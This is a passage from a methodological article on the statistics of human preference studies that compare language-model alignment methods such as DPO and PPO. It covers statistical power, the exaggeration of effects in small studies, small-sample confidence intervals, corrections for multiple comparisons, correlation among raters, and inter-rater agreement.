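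In a study of 100 judgments, 60% is the smallest observed win rate that counts as evidence of a preference, while 64% is the true win rate needed for the study to reach that cutoff four times out of five. The two are easy to confuse, as happened in *SFT-TA* (2025), which compares fine-tuned language model agents with a human baseline at finding themes in text. According to its power calculation, 100 paired outputs could reliably detect a true win rate of 70%, and its experimenters then required an observed win rate above 70% before declaring an improvement. A system with a true win rate of exactly 70% would fail that requirement about half the time.

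*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes reporting three figures with benchmark results: the smallest detectable difference, the sample size needed to detect a difference that would matter, and the actual sample size divided by the needed one. The paper is about benchmarks on which models answer the same prompts, but the last figure can be used for human panels too. A team that wants to detect a true win rate of 55% needs 785 judgments, so a team with 100 has 13% of what it needs.

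The human comparison of PPO with iterated DPO by Xu and colleagues had 71 decisive judgments, if its figures are counts. A study of that size has about 13% power if the true win rate is 55%, and about 39% if it is 60%. The study found no significant difference, but that result was likely even if one method was clearly better.

### How far apart are real models?

Lee measured the margins between real chat models in two public collections of human votes: Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts, and MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts. Lee dropped the ties and kept the 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive judgments, along with 15 pairs from MT-Bench.

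Most of these pairs were easy to separate. The median Arena margin was 32 points (a win rate of 82%), which takes only 26 judgments to detect at 90% power. But 6 of the 34 Arena pairs had margins of 10 points or less, and their median margin of 7.2 points takes 506 judgments to detect. On MT-Bench, 3 of the 15 pairs were that close, with a median margin of 3.7 points, which takes 1,878 judgments.

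These counts are small, so the 18% and 20% of close pairs are rough estimates. They also probably understate the problem for research on alignment methods. The models in these collections often differ in size, developer and training data, while a careful comparison of DPO with PPO starts both from the same model and uses the same preference data. The resulting answers should usually be much closer in quality. The three direct human comparisons between preference-training methods discussed earlier had observed margins of 4, 8 and 11 points, two of them below 10. Published margins also tend to be too large, for reasons the next part explains.

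Lee also found close comparisons in other fields. Of 66 pairs of models on BigCodeArena, where people judge programs after running them, 41% had margins of 10 points or less. That figure is less reliable because Lee included pairs with as few as 10 judgments, at which an observed margin is typically off by about 16 points.

A team could try to reduce the number of judgments it needs by first collecting a few on each type of prompt, then concentrating on the types where the two models differ most. Lee proves that this gives no substantial advantage when the preference is spread evenly over prompt types, as it mostly was in these data. When Lee simulated the strategy on existing votes, average power rose from 6.7% to 8.1% on MT-Bench and did not rise on Arena. The strategy also changes what the win rate measures, since it covers prompts chosen because the models differ on them rather than the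 prompts people ordinarily write.

Lee also argues that fixed benchmarks make differences easier to detect because their prompts vary less. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. But the overall margins don't clearly support the claim. The median margin was 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32 on Arena, and close pairs were slightly more common on MT-Bench. The samples are small (15 and 34 pairs), so neither difference is strong evidence.

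Lee's more important conclusion is that a null result from a human evaluation often means too few judgments and not two equally good models. The confidence interval shows which. The simple interval for PPO against iterated DPO ran from 42% to 65%, so the data are compatible with a clear win for PPO, a modest win for iterated DPO, or no difference. If 1,000 independent judgments gave a win rate of 51%, the interval would run from 48% to 54%, and a reader could rule out any large difference. (Showing formally that two methods are equivalent requires a different test, with a margin chosen in advance.)

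### Small studies exaggerate

Low power also exaggerates the effects that do reach significance. If the true win rate is 55%, a study of 100 judgments has about 17% power. A method needs at least 60 wins for a significant result, which is 10 points above 50%. The true rate is only 5 points above, so every significant win at this sample size reports at least twice the true margin. A study that observed the true rate of 55% would not reach significance.

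van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that this exaggeration gets worse as power falls, and they give an exact formula for its average size. The table below applies their formula to a true win rate of 55%.

| Judgments | Power | Smallest significant win rate | Average significant win rate | Average overstatement of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
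| 25 | 8% | 70% | 74% | 4.8 times |
| 50 | 11% | 64% | 67% | 3.4 times |
| 100 | 17% | 60% | 62% | 2.5 times |
| 200 | 29% | 57% | 59% | 1.8 times |
| 400 | 52% | 55% | 57% | 1.4 times |
| 800 | 81% | 53% | 56% | 1.1 times |

(The averages count the size of the margin whichever method wins, since a few significant results favour the worse one.)

With only 50 judgments, an observed effect has to be big to be statistically significant. A big effect in a small study is therefore weaker evidence of a big true effect than readers often assume.

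Medicine has the same problem. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) gives an average overstatement of 2.9 times for a trial with the median power of 13%. At even lower power, significant results also start to point the wrong way. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites an example by the statisticians Gelman and Carlin with 6% power, in which significant results overstated the effect 9.7 times on average and 24% had the wrong sign. A preference study with 100 judgments has about that much power if the true win rate is 51.2%. If the true win rate is 55%, only about 1% of significant results favour the wrong method. So for the margins that alignment papers usually claim, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

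Confidence intervals don't fully protect against this. Van Zwet and Cator show that when power is below about 50%, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time. With a true win rate of 55% and 100 judgments, about 84% of these intervals contain it.

They recommend shrinkage, which means pulling the estimate towards zero by an amount that depends on how noisy the study is. In the simplest version, the researcher assumes that true margins follow a normal curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The best estimate is then

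$$\text{shrunken margin} = \text{observed margin} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

where s is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. Suppose true margins between competing alignment methods have a standard deviation of 5 points. A study of 100 judgments also has a standard error of 5 points, so the formula halves its margin, and an observed 62% becomes 56%. The 58% for DPO over PPO from Rafailov and colleagues came from 272 judgments, with a standard error of about 3 points if they were independent. Shrinkage moves it to about 56%.

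The weak point is that nobody has a good estimate of τ for alignment methods, and it is hard to get one from the published literature because significant results are more likely to be published. Still, not shrinking the estimated win rate at all means assuming that a true win rate of 90% is as plausible as one of 52%, which is hard to defend for two versions of the same model.

Card and colleagues looked for signs of such distortion in 117 rating-scale comparisons from 41 EMNLP 2019 papers. About 69% of the experiments used 100 items or fewer. Larger experiments tended to find slightly smaller effects, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, but the correlation was weak and not significant (p = 0.32). The case that published effects in this field are exaggerated therefore relies more on calculations about low power than on direct evidence of missing studies.

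### Intervals for small samples

The usual confidence interval for a win rate p̂, sometimes called the Wald interval, uses the normal approximation:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

The normal-approximation interval is unreliable when samples are small or win rates are extreme. If a model wins 9 of 10 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 71% to 109%. If it wins 20 of 20, the interval is the single point 100%, even though twenty judgments still leave uncertainty about the true win rate.

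Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples. They drew true success rates uniformly between 0 and 100%, simulated many small datasets for each, and calculated intervals in several ways. With 100 observations, the nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data thousands of times, were also too narrow.

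The first alternative they recommend is the Wilson interval. For w wins and l losses in n judgments, its two ends are

$$\frac{w + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 \pm z\sqrt{\,w\,l/n + \tfrac{1}{4}z^2\,}}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The 95% Wilson interval for a win rate stays between 0% and 100%, and its centre is closer to 50% than the observed win rate is. It runs from 60% to 98% for 9 wins out of 10, and from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

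The second is a Bayesian interval. It starts from the assumption that every true win rate is equally plausible, then updates on the data. After w wins and l losses, the plausible values follow a Beta(1 + w, 1 + l) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. The same distribution gives the probability that one method is better than the other. After 60 wins and 40 losses, the probability that the true win rate is above 50% is about 98%, given that starting assumption. However, a flat starting assumption does little to correct exaggeration. Correcting it would require an assumption that favours small margins, as in the shrinkage example, and Bowyer and colleagues avoid such assumptions because they are hard to justify.

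For most alignment comparisons, the choice of interval matters less than their results might suggest, because their 92.5% is an average over all true rates, including extreme ones. With 100 judgments and a true win rate of 55%, the Wald and Wilson intervals both contain the true value about 94% of the time. At a true win rate of 95%, the Wald interval contains it only about 88% of the time. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) used the Wald method in a human study with 107 samples, in which people chose between answers from four training methods. On one dataset, the paper's new method, COALA, got 39.1% of the choices, with an interval from 29.9% to 48.3%. The Wilson interval would have been 30.4% to 48.6%. Comparing this result with the wrong null hypothesis is a much bigger risk. With four options, no preference means 25% each, so 39.1% is a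 good result. But an interval above 25% doesn't show that COALA beat its closest rival, which requires comparing those two directly.

The Wilson interval is still the sensible default, because it takes no extra effort and also works in extreme cases. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached the same conclusion for samples of 15 to 100, using a larger set of simulations. The accompanying software, evalstats, chooses a method automatically and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo also strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

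The two papers differ on which interval to use for the difference between two success rates measured on the same items, as when both methods are compared with a shared reference. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. Arawjo found that Bonett and Price's simpler adjustment of the Wald interval had better worst-case coverage and controlled false alarms better.

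### Comparing more than two methods

Papers usually report tests of more than one pair of methods. Comparing four methods with each other takes six tests, and each test at the 0.05 level adds another chance of a false positive. If the six tests were independent and all four methods were equally good, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated this situation with four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. At least one pair came out significantly different in 19% of the simulations, almost four times the intended 5%. The figure is below the 26% expected from independent tests because each model appears in three comparisons, and a model that scores high by chance does well in all three.

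The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For six tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. In the simulation, this reduced the false alarm rate to 4.2%. Holm's method gives the same protection with a little more power. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

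The correction can change a paper's conclusions. Mandujano Reyes compared six open models of similar accuracy on 1,497 multiple-choice questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three after.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also raises the number of judgments needed. With six tests, the z-value required for significance rises from 1.96 to 2.64. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% power then takes about 1,210 judgments for each pair instead of 785, or more than 7,000 for all six. A team can reduce this number by deciding in advance which comparisons matter. To show that a new method beats three older ones, for example, it needs three tests instead of six. More elaborate corrections also help, because they account for the overlap between tests. For p-values, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's correction and, with at least 30 items, Romano and Wolf's.

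Rafailov and colleagues made three comparisons in their human study, so the significance threshold corrected for multiple comparisons is 0.017. If the judgments are independent, their result favoring DPO over PPO has a p-value of about 0.008, which is below that threshold.

Readers can correct only for comparisons they know about. A team may try several temperatures, values of β or checkpoints and report only the best. Suppose it tests five variants against a baseline, with 100 separate judgments each, and all five are exactly as good as the baseline. On average, the highest of the five win rates will be about 56%.

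## Why does the number of raters matter as well as the number of judgments?

The sample sizes so far are based on treating every judgment as independent of the others. Suppose five people each judge 100 pairs of answers. One of them likes short replies and another distrusts bullet points, and each applies that taste to all 100 pairs. Replacing one rater with someone of different tastes could shift up to 100 judgments in the same direction. These 500 judgments therefore hold much less information than 500 judgments from 500 people.

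Judgments can also overlap because they share an item, since people who read the same two answers tend to agree.

### Measuring the overlap

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike judgments are that share a rater or an item. It runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For raters it has a concrete meaning. Give each person a personal win rate, the share of pairs on which they would prefer system A if they judged an unlimited number. Then

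$$\rho_{\text{rater}} = \frac{\text{variance of personal win rates}}{p(1-p)}$$

where p is the overall win rate. A rater correlation of 0.025 sounds negligible. Near an even split, though, it means that personal win rates have a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the average is 55%, roughly two thirds of people would fall between 47% and 63%.

The design effect is the factor by which this likeness inflates the variance of the win rate. If each rater makes m judgments, every judgment has m − 1 others that share its rater, and each of those adds a correlation of ρ:

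$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad \text{effective sample size} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

The same formula works for items, with m as the number of judgments per item. When judgments share both raters and items, the two extra terms are added together.

With five raters, 100 judgments each and a rater correlation of 0.025, the design effect is about 3.5, so the 500 judgments are as precise as 144 independent ones. A test that treats all 500 as independent will give a significant result for two equally good systems about 29% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

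Simulations based on real raters give error rates of this order. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had 60 crowdworkers judge the coherence of summaries and another 60 judge their repetitiveness. They fitted a statistical model to the results and used it to simulate studies in which all systems were equally good. Each simulated study had 100 documents and three judgments per summary, but the total number of raters varied from 3 to 300. Standard tests that ignore which rater made each judgment gave up to eight times as many false positives as they should, and the problem was worse with fewer raters.

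These simulations used scores on a seven-point scale. Some of the variation in scores arises because some raters are harsher than others. This difference cancels out when each rater chooses between two answers, but a rater's tendency to favour one system's style does not. In a win rate, the rater correlation measures that tendency.

### These raters, or people like them?

The importance of the overlap between one rater's judgments depends on what a team claims. If the team says only that its five raters preferred DPO's answers, those raters' tastes are part of what it set out to measure. It can then estimate the panel's average preference as precisely as it likes by adding more items.

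If the team says that people like its raters prefer DPO's answers, the five are a sample, and another five would have given a different result. With R raters who share the work equally, I items and n judgments, the variance of the win rate is approximately

$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{\rho_{\text{rater}}}{R} + \frac{\rho_{\text{item}}}{I} + \frac{1-\rho_{\text{rater}}-\rho_{\text{item}}}{n}\right]$$

More judgments shrink the last term and more items shrink the middle one, but only more raters can shrink the first. With R raters, the effective sample size cannot exceed R/ρ_rater, no matter how many judgments they make.

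The table shows this effect for a study of 500 judgments on 500 different items, with a rater correlation of 0.025. The last column gives the ceiling for each number of raters.

| Raters | Judgments each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Ceiling with unlimited judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 167 | 5.1 | 97 | 120 |
| 5 | 100 | 3.5 | 144 | 200 |
| 10 | 50 | 2.2 | 225 | 400 |
| 25 | 20 | 1.5 | 339 | 1,000 |
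| 100 | 5 | 1.1 | 455 | 4,000 |

At this correlation, a panel needs at least 20 people to supply the 785 independent judgments required to detect a true win rate of 55% with 80% power. With three raters, the median in the recent audit of published evaluations, the smallest true win rate a panel can detect is about 63%.

### The DPO result, reworked

The DPO paper describes its human study in enough detail to try this on a real result. DPO won 58% of 272 judgments against PPO, with a naive interval of 52% to 64%.

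When two raters judged the same pair of summaries, they agreed 65% of the time. Two people who each picked DPO 58% of the time, with no regard to the summaries in front of them, would agree on 0.58² + 0.42², or about 51%, of pairs. The item correlation is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters actually reached:

$$\rho_{\text{item}} = \frac{0.65 - 0.513}{1 - 0.513} \approx 0.28$$

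Nearly every judgment shares its item with only one other, so the design effect is about 1.25. The interval widens to about 51–65%, which still excludes an even split.

Correlation between judgments by the same rater could affect the result more, because each of the 11 raters (an inferred number) made about 25 judgments. The design effect becomes 1.25 + 23.7 × ρ_rater, where ρ_rater is that correlation. The lower end of the interval reaches 50% when the design effect is 1.86, so a rater correlation above roughly 0.025 would make the result non-significant.

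The paper doesn't report this correlation or the individual raters' win rates, but data from other tasks give a rough idea of what is plausible. Card and colleagues analysed several large datasets in which workers scored machine-written text and translations, and estimated how much workers differ in the gap they see between two models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of that gap across workers was 0.04 in their low-variance setting and 0.11 in their high-variance setting, which they describe as typical of most of the data. If workers chose whichever text they would score higher, these figures would imply correlations of about 0.015 and 0.05, which fall on either side of the 0.025 threshold.

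Those workers were mostly more varied than Stanford computer scientists, whose tastes may be more alike. But results from a narrower pool of raters also apply to a narrower population.

A 95% interval also needs a correction for having only 11 raters. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is correct only when the standard error is known. If a team estimates the standard error from the differences among 11 raters, the multiplier should be 2.23, from the t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. The interval then runs from about 50.5% to 65.5%, even with a rater correlation of zero. A correlation of 0.008, or a standard deviation of about 4 points in raters' personal win rates, widens the interval to include 50%.

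These calculations are approximate because they assume equal workloads and a normal curve, and use rounded published percentages. A reported 58% of 272 could be 157, 158 or 159 wins, so the threshold before the t-correction could be between 0.020 and 0.035. The agreement rate comes from only about 120 pairs, so the true item correlation could be between 0.1 and 0.45, but varying it across this range moves the ends of the interval by less than half a point.

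The result is decent evidence that these volunteers preferred DPO's summaries, but it doesn't rule out that people like them have no preference. The same study's SFT comparison had only five raters, so the multiplier is 2.78 and the interval widens to 31% to 55%, even before allowing for rater correlation. The 17% win rate for PPO at temperature 1 is so far from 50% that the difference would remain clear under any plausible correlation.

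In the later study that favoured PPO, four people judged each pair, but the total number of people is unknown. The p-values here assume that its figures are percentages of 400 judgments and that the item correlation of 0.28 also applies to this study. If every judgment came from a different person, the p-value would be about 0.004. If the same four people judged every pair and their rater correlation was 0.025, it would be about 0.14, after correcting for the small number of raters. Steen and Markert found the same gap in reporting elsewhere, with only 26 of 95 human evaluations of summaries from 2017 to 2019 fully describing who judged what.

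### Analyses that keep track of raters

A mixed-effects model estimates the average preference and the differences between raters and items together. For choices between two answers, it can take the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A preferred})}{P(\text{B preferred})} = \beta + u_{\text{rater}} + v_{\text{item}}$$

Here β is the preference of a typical rater on a typical item, u is how far a particular rater leans towards A, and v is how far a particular item favours A. The model assumes that u and v follow normal curves centred on zero and estimates the width of each. The more raters differ, the larger the standard error of β. Steen and Markert recommend this kind of model for scores, and Card and colleagues suggest a version for head-to-head choices when raters or items repeat.

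Resampling serves a similar purpose without assuming normal distributions. The analyst draws raters at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, then draws items the same way. The new dataset contains the judgments that the drawn raters made on the drawn items, and its win rate is one possible result of repeating the study. The analyst repeats this process several thousand times to estimate how much the win rate varies.

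When resampling ratings to test a difference between models, it is important to keep each rater's judgments together. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of separating them. They used DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety, to simulate two models, and made one worse by randomly altering 30% of its responses. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 when they resampled whole raters. It fell to 0.019 when they drew raters afresh for every conversation, as though nobody had rated more than one.

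In a second dataset, raters had worked through batches of 20 social media comments. The team needed 500 ratings to find a significant difference in accuracy when it ignored the batches, and 2,500 when it accounted for them. Both tasks were safety or toxicity ratings, not preferences, so the exact numbers won't transfer to win rates, but judgments from a person with consistent tastes give overlapping information in either kind of data.

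With three to five raters, both methods become unreliable. A mixed-effects model has to use those few raters to estimate how much people differ, and it often estimates that they don't differ at all. If three raters judge 100 pairs each and the true rater correlation is 0.025, the usual estimate of the variance between raters will be zero in about a quarter of studies. Mandujano Reyes ran into this problem with clustered test questions, and the software switched without warning to an ordinary analysis that showed no clustering.

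Resampling three raters gives only ten possible panels, and one draw in nine contains the same person three times. It also understates the variation between raters by a third on average.

A simpler option is to calculate each rater's win rate and treat those rates as the data. Suppose three raters judge 100 pairs each and prefer system A 55%, 60% and 65% of the time. If all 300 judgments are treated as independent, the 95% interval around the 60% average runs from 54% to 66%. Using the three win rates as the data widens it to 48% to 72%, because the multiplier for a 95% interval with three raters is 4.30. This method accounts for differences between raters, but it still ignores any overlap in the items they judged.

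If the analyst counts only which system each rater preferred overall, even a unanimous panel of five gives a p-value of 0.06. A panel needs at least six raters to get below 0.05.

### More raters or more items?

Most teams have a fixed number of judgments to divide. The table below applies the variance formula to 300 judgments, using the item correlation of 0.28 from the DPO study and a rater correlation of 0.025.

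| Raters | Items | Judgments per item | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 74 |
| 3 | 300 | 1 | 86 |
| 12 | 100 | 3 | 139 |
| 12 | 300 | 1 | 188 |
| 30 | 300 | 1 | 245 |

Using more raters helps most here, and giving each rater different items helps further. Some overlap is still useful because agreement between raters can't be measured without it. The table leaves out the cost of recruiting and training raters, which is a practical reason to prefer fewer raters with more work each.

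Card and colleagues simulated the most common design in their survey, in which three workers each score the same 100 items. In the high-variance setting, the design had adequate power to detect only very large differences, of 0.2 or more on their 0-to-1 scale. By the variance formula, their estimates imply that about 86% of the uncertainty in that design comes from the three workers' differing views of the two models. Quadrupling the items to 400 would reduce the standard error by only about 5%, while going from three workers to ten would reduce it by over 40%.

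They advise using more workers per item. But in their simulations every worker scores every item, so adding workers also adds judgments. The simulations therefore don't test how to divide a fixed budget.

Steen and Markert found that, for the same number of judgments, studies with one judgment per summary were more reliable and more powerful than studies with several. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly reports that rating n documents once gave more stable system rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Using many raters is compatible with collecting one judgment per item, because a team can divide the items among the raters.

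Another set of simulations seems to point the other way. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, compared two simulated models that predicted human ratings, for example of how toxic a comment is. The best balance between the number of items and the number of ratings per item depended on the metric. When they measured the average distance between a model's ratings and the human ones, collecting many ratings per item worked better, in some cases as many as 100. When they counted the items on which one model came closer to the human ratings than the other, it was better to have more items with fewer ratings each.

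The difference comes from what the ratings are for. In the first case, the average human rating is the target, and noise in it makes every distance measured from it less accurate. A small change in the target often doesn't change which model is closer, so the count of wins is less sensitive to noise. A preference study of dialogue has no separate target. Its win rate is an average of the raters' choices, so the variance formula applies and favours more items. Homan and colleagues also treat ratings of different items as independent, as if nobody rated more than one item, so their results can't show how many different people a study needs.

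The largest direct test of panel size comes from synthetic speech. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected over 120,000 comparisons of seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages from more than 1,900 native speakers. They then looked for the smallest subset that still ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. They needed about 100 raters to compare all seven systems and about 200 to compare five. With 200 raters, they also needed about 1,000 different sentences, or 500 when comparing three systems.

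These numbers can't serve as a rule for dialogue. The listeners probably varied more than readers of English chat replies do, because they covered ten languages and had tastes for particular voices, and that would raise the number of raters needed. But the systems' overall win rates ranged from 19% to 70%, and systems that unequal are easier to rank than DPO and PPO. Two of the speech systems had scores that implied a head-to-head win rate of about 51%, and they remained statistically tied with more than 30,000 comparisons each. Adding raters also added comparisons, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of adding new people.

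### Why Arena votes look independent

Lee concluded that correlated judgments could not explain why so many model comparisons are hard to settle. For each pair of models in the Chatbot Arena data, Lee compared the ordinary standard error with one that allows for any correlation between votes on the same prompt. The two were practically identical, with a median ratio of 1.000.

That result follows from how Arena works. Visitors write their own prompts, so for a given pair of models almost every prompt has one vote. Lee found only one prompt with two votes among the well-sampled pairs. With one vote per prompt (m = 1), the design effect is 1 + (1 − 1)ρ, which equals 1 whatever the correlation. The check therefore shows that Arena prompts rarely repeat. It doesn't test whether people who judge the same prompt tend to agree, as they clearly did in the DPO study.

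Lee also grouped the votes only by prompt, not by voter. Even if few Arena visitors vote often enough for their individual tastes to affect the results, each person's tastes can matter much more in a panel of five colleagues who judge 100 pairs each.

Lee's own worst-case calculation suits such a panel better. It treats all judgments as one correlated group, as if one person had made them. With a correlation of 0.0001 within the group, detecting a 55% win rate with 90% power takes 1,174 judgments instead of 1,051. With a correlation of 0.001, no number of judgments is enough, because the group's effective sample size can't exceed 1,000 (1/0.001). The correlation would be that high if raters' personal win rates had a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points.

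## How consistent are raters, and does it matter who they are?

Two people who read the same pair of answers typically pick the same one 60% to 80% of the time. In a small study from 2026, ten people who judged the same answers twice, three days apart, repeated their first choice 68% of the time. If this inconsistency is random, it makes the gap between two systems look smaller without favouring either of them. Stable differences between raters, such as a taste for short replies, can be a bigger problem because they can change which system wins.

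### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters make the same choice. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs of answers. Both pick system A on 50 pairs and both pick system B on 20, so their raw agreement is 70%. They disagree on the other 30 pairs, with each rater picking A on 15 of them.

Some of this agreement would happen by luck. Each rater picked A on 65 of the 100 pairs. If they had chosen blindly at that rate, both would have picked A on about 42% of pairs (0.65 × 0.65) and both would have picked B on about 12% (0.35 × 0.35), for a total of 54.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck with the same formula that gave the item correlation for the DPO study:

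$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.70 - 0.545}{1 - 0.545} \approx 0.34$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters and calculates chance agreement from all raters' pooled choices. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It still works when some raters skip items, and, like a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, it can treat "slightly better" against "about the same" as a smaller disagreement than a full reversal. For plain choices between two answers, all three measures usually give similar values.

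Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. If two raters each pick A on 90 of 100 pairs and make the same choice on 84, their raw agreement is 84%, but chance alone would give 82%, so their kappa is only 0.11. Readers therefore need the raw agreement, kappa and win rate.

### What studies have reported

In the human study by Rafailov and colleagues, raters agreed 65% of the time when comparing DPO with PPO, which implies a kappa of about 0.28. Raters agreed 87% of the time when comparing PPO at two temperatures, for a kappa of about 0.54.

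In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), two of the paper's authors judged 200 pairs of answers to dialogue prompts from Anthropic HH. Each pair compared a PPO-trained model with the SFT model it had started from. The two raters agreed on 78% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.53. Their disagreements on the other 44 pairs ran in both directions and almost cancelled out, so the PPO model's overall win rate was 70% with one rater and 71.5% with the other.

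*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports a much lower figure on the same dataset. In that study, 33 students on a graduate computer science course judged 720 answer pairs from the dataset, with two students per pair. The students agreed 59% of the time, and their weighted kappa was 0.40.

Much of the gap between 78% and 59% may come from the form the students used. It offered "no preference" as an ordinary option, and they chose it 20% of the time. On 22% of pairs, exactly one of the two students chose it, which counts as a disagreement. They picked opposite answers on only 19% of pairs. When both students picked an answer, they agreed about 72% of the time.

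The lowest figure, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.17, comes from *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024). If raters chose each of the two options equally often overall, that corresponds to raw agreement of about 58%. The study collected about three judgments on each of 200 pairs from 30 people recruited through the recruitment site Prolific. The texts concerned US support for the Hong Kong protests, and raters judged which one was better at winning readers' support. Guessing how a text will affect other people is probably harder than choosing the reply one would rather receive.

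| Study | Comparison | Raters | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Summaries, DPO against PPO | Volunteers, mostly computer scientists | 65% | 0.28 (calculated) |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Summaries, PPO at two temperatures | Volunteers, mostly computer scientists | 87% | 0.54 (calculated) |
| Fu and colleagues | HH dialogue, PPO against SFT | 2 authors | 78% | 0.53 |
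| Dsouza and Kovatchev | HH dialogue, stored answers | 33 students | 59% | 0.40 (weighted) |
| Lin and colleagues | Texts on the Hong Kong protests | 30 Prolific participants | not stated | 0.17 |

Rates are similar in large commercial projects. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report that the contractors who labelled training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and those in a separate group about 77%. The 63% that Bai and colleagues found on HH is lower, which is no surprise because it measures agreement between two different groups, Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

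### Why close systems lower agreement

Agreement depends on the answers as well as on the raters. If a share q of all people would pick answer A, two randomly chosen people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². That is about 90% when 95 in 100 people prefer A, 68% when 80 do, and 52% when 60 do. So even careful raters will often disagree about two answers of similar quality.

The two agreement rates in the DPO study fit this pattern. Raising the temperature to 1 made PPO's summaries much worse, and raters mostly agreed that they were worse. DPO's and PPO's summaries were closer in quality, and agreement was 22 points lower.

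*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) provides a second example. It compares three versions of a small language model: a baseline, one trained with extra SFT examples, and one trained with the same examples plus extra preference pairs for DPO. Three specialists judged every comparison. Fleiss' kappa was 0.18 and 0.15 for the two comparisons with the baseline, and 0.04 for the comparison between the two extended models. The same specialists judged all three comparisons under the same instructions, so less careful rating is an unlikely explanation for the lower agreement. The two extended models differed only in a small part of their training data.

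The stored answers in HH are often close as well. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) scored their harmlessness with a reward model and found only a marginal difference between preferred and rejected answers. This may help explain the modest agreement rates on that dataset.

Raters can agree closely even when the win rate is near 50%. If system A writes clearly better answers on half the prompts and system B on the other half, raters can agree on every pair while the win rate is exactly 50%. Agreement drops when the two answers to a prompt are close in quality, as they often are when both methods start from the same model.

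Some evidence also suggests that disagreement doesn't come from the pairs alone. Dsouza and Kovatchev had their students judge the same material in two formats, once by choosing between two answers and once by scoring each answer separately from 1 to 5. If certain pairs were hard to judge in themselves, students should have disagreed about the same ones both times. The overlap between the two sets of strongly disputed items was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the difficulty depends more on the format than on the items. That conclusion may be too strong, because with only two students per pair, disagreement on any particular pair is partly chance, and the overlap would be low even if some pairs were harder than others.

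Closely matched answers, differing tastes and careless raters can all produce a low kappa. Asking the same rater to judge the same comparison twice helps to separate these causes.

### Do raters agree with themselves?

Few preference studies repeat any items. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people like chatbot replies that draw on stored facts about them. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and used queries from the participants' own ChatGPT histories. For each query, a model wrote one reply with access to notes about the participant and one without. Participants rated one reply "much better" or "slightly better", or said the two were about the same.

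Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (74%) but only 17 of 29 slight ones (59%), which is not much above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to train and test their model.

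The drop from 74% to 59% is plausible but not well established. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time.

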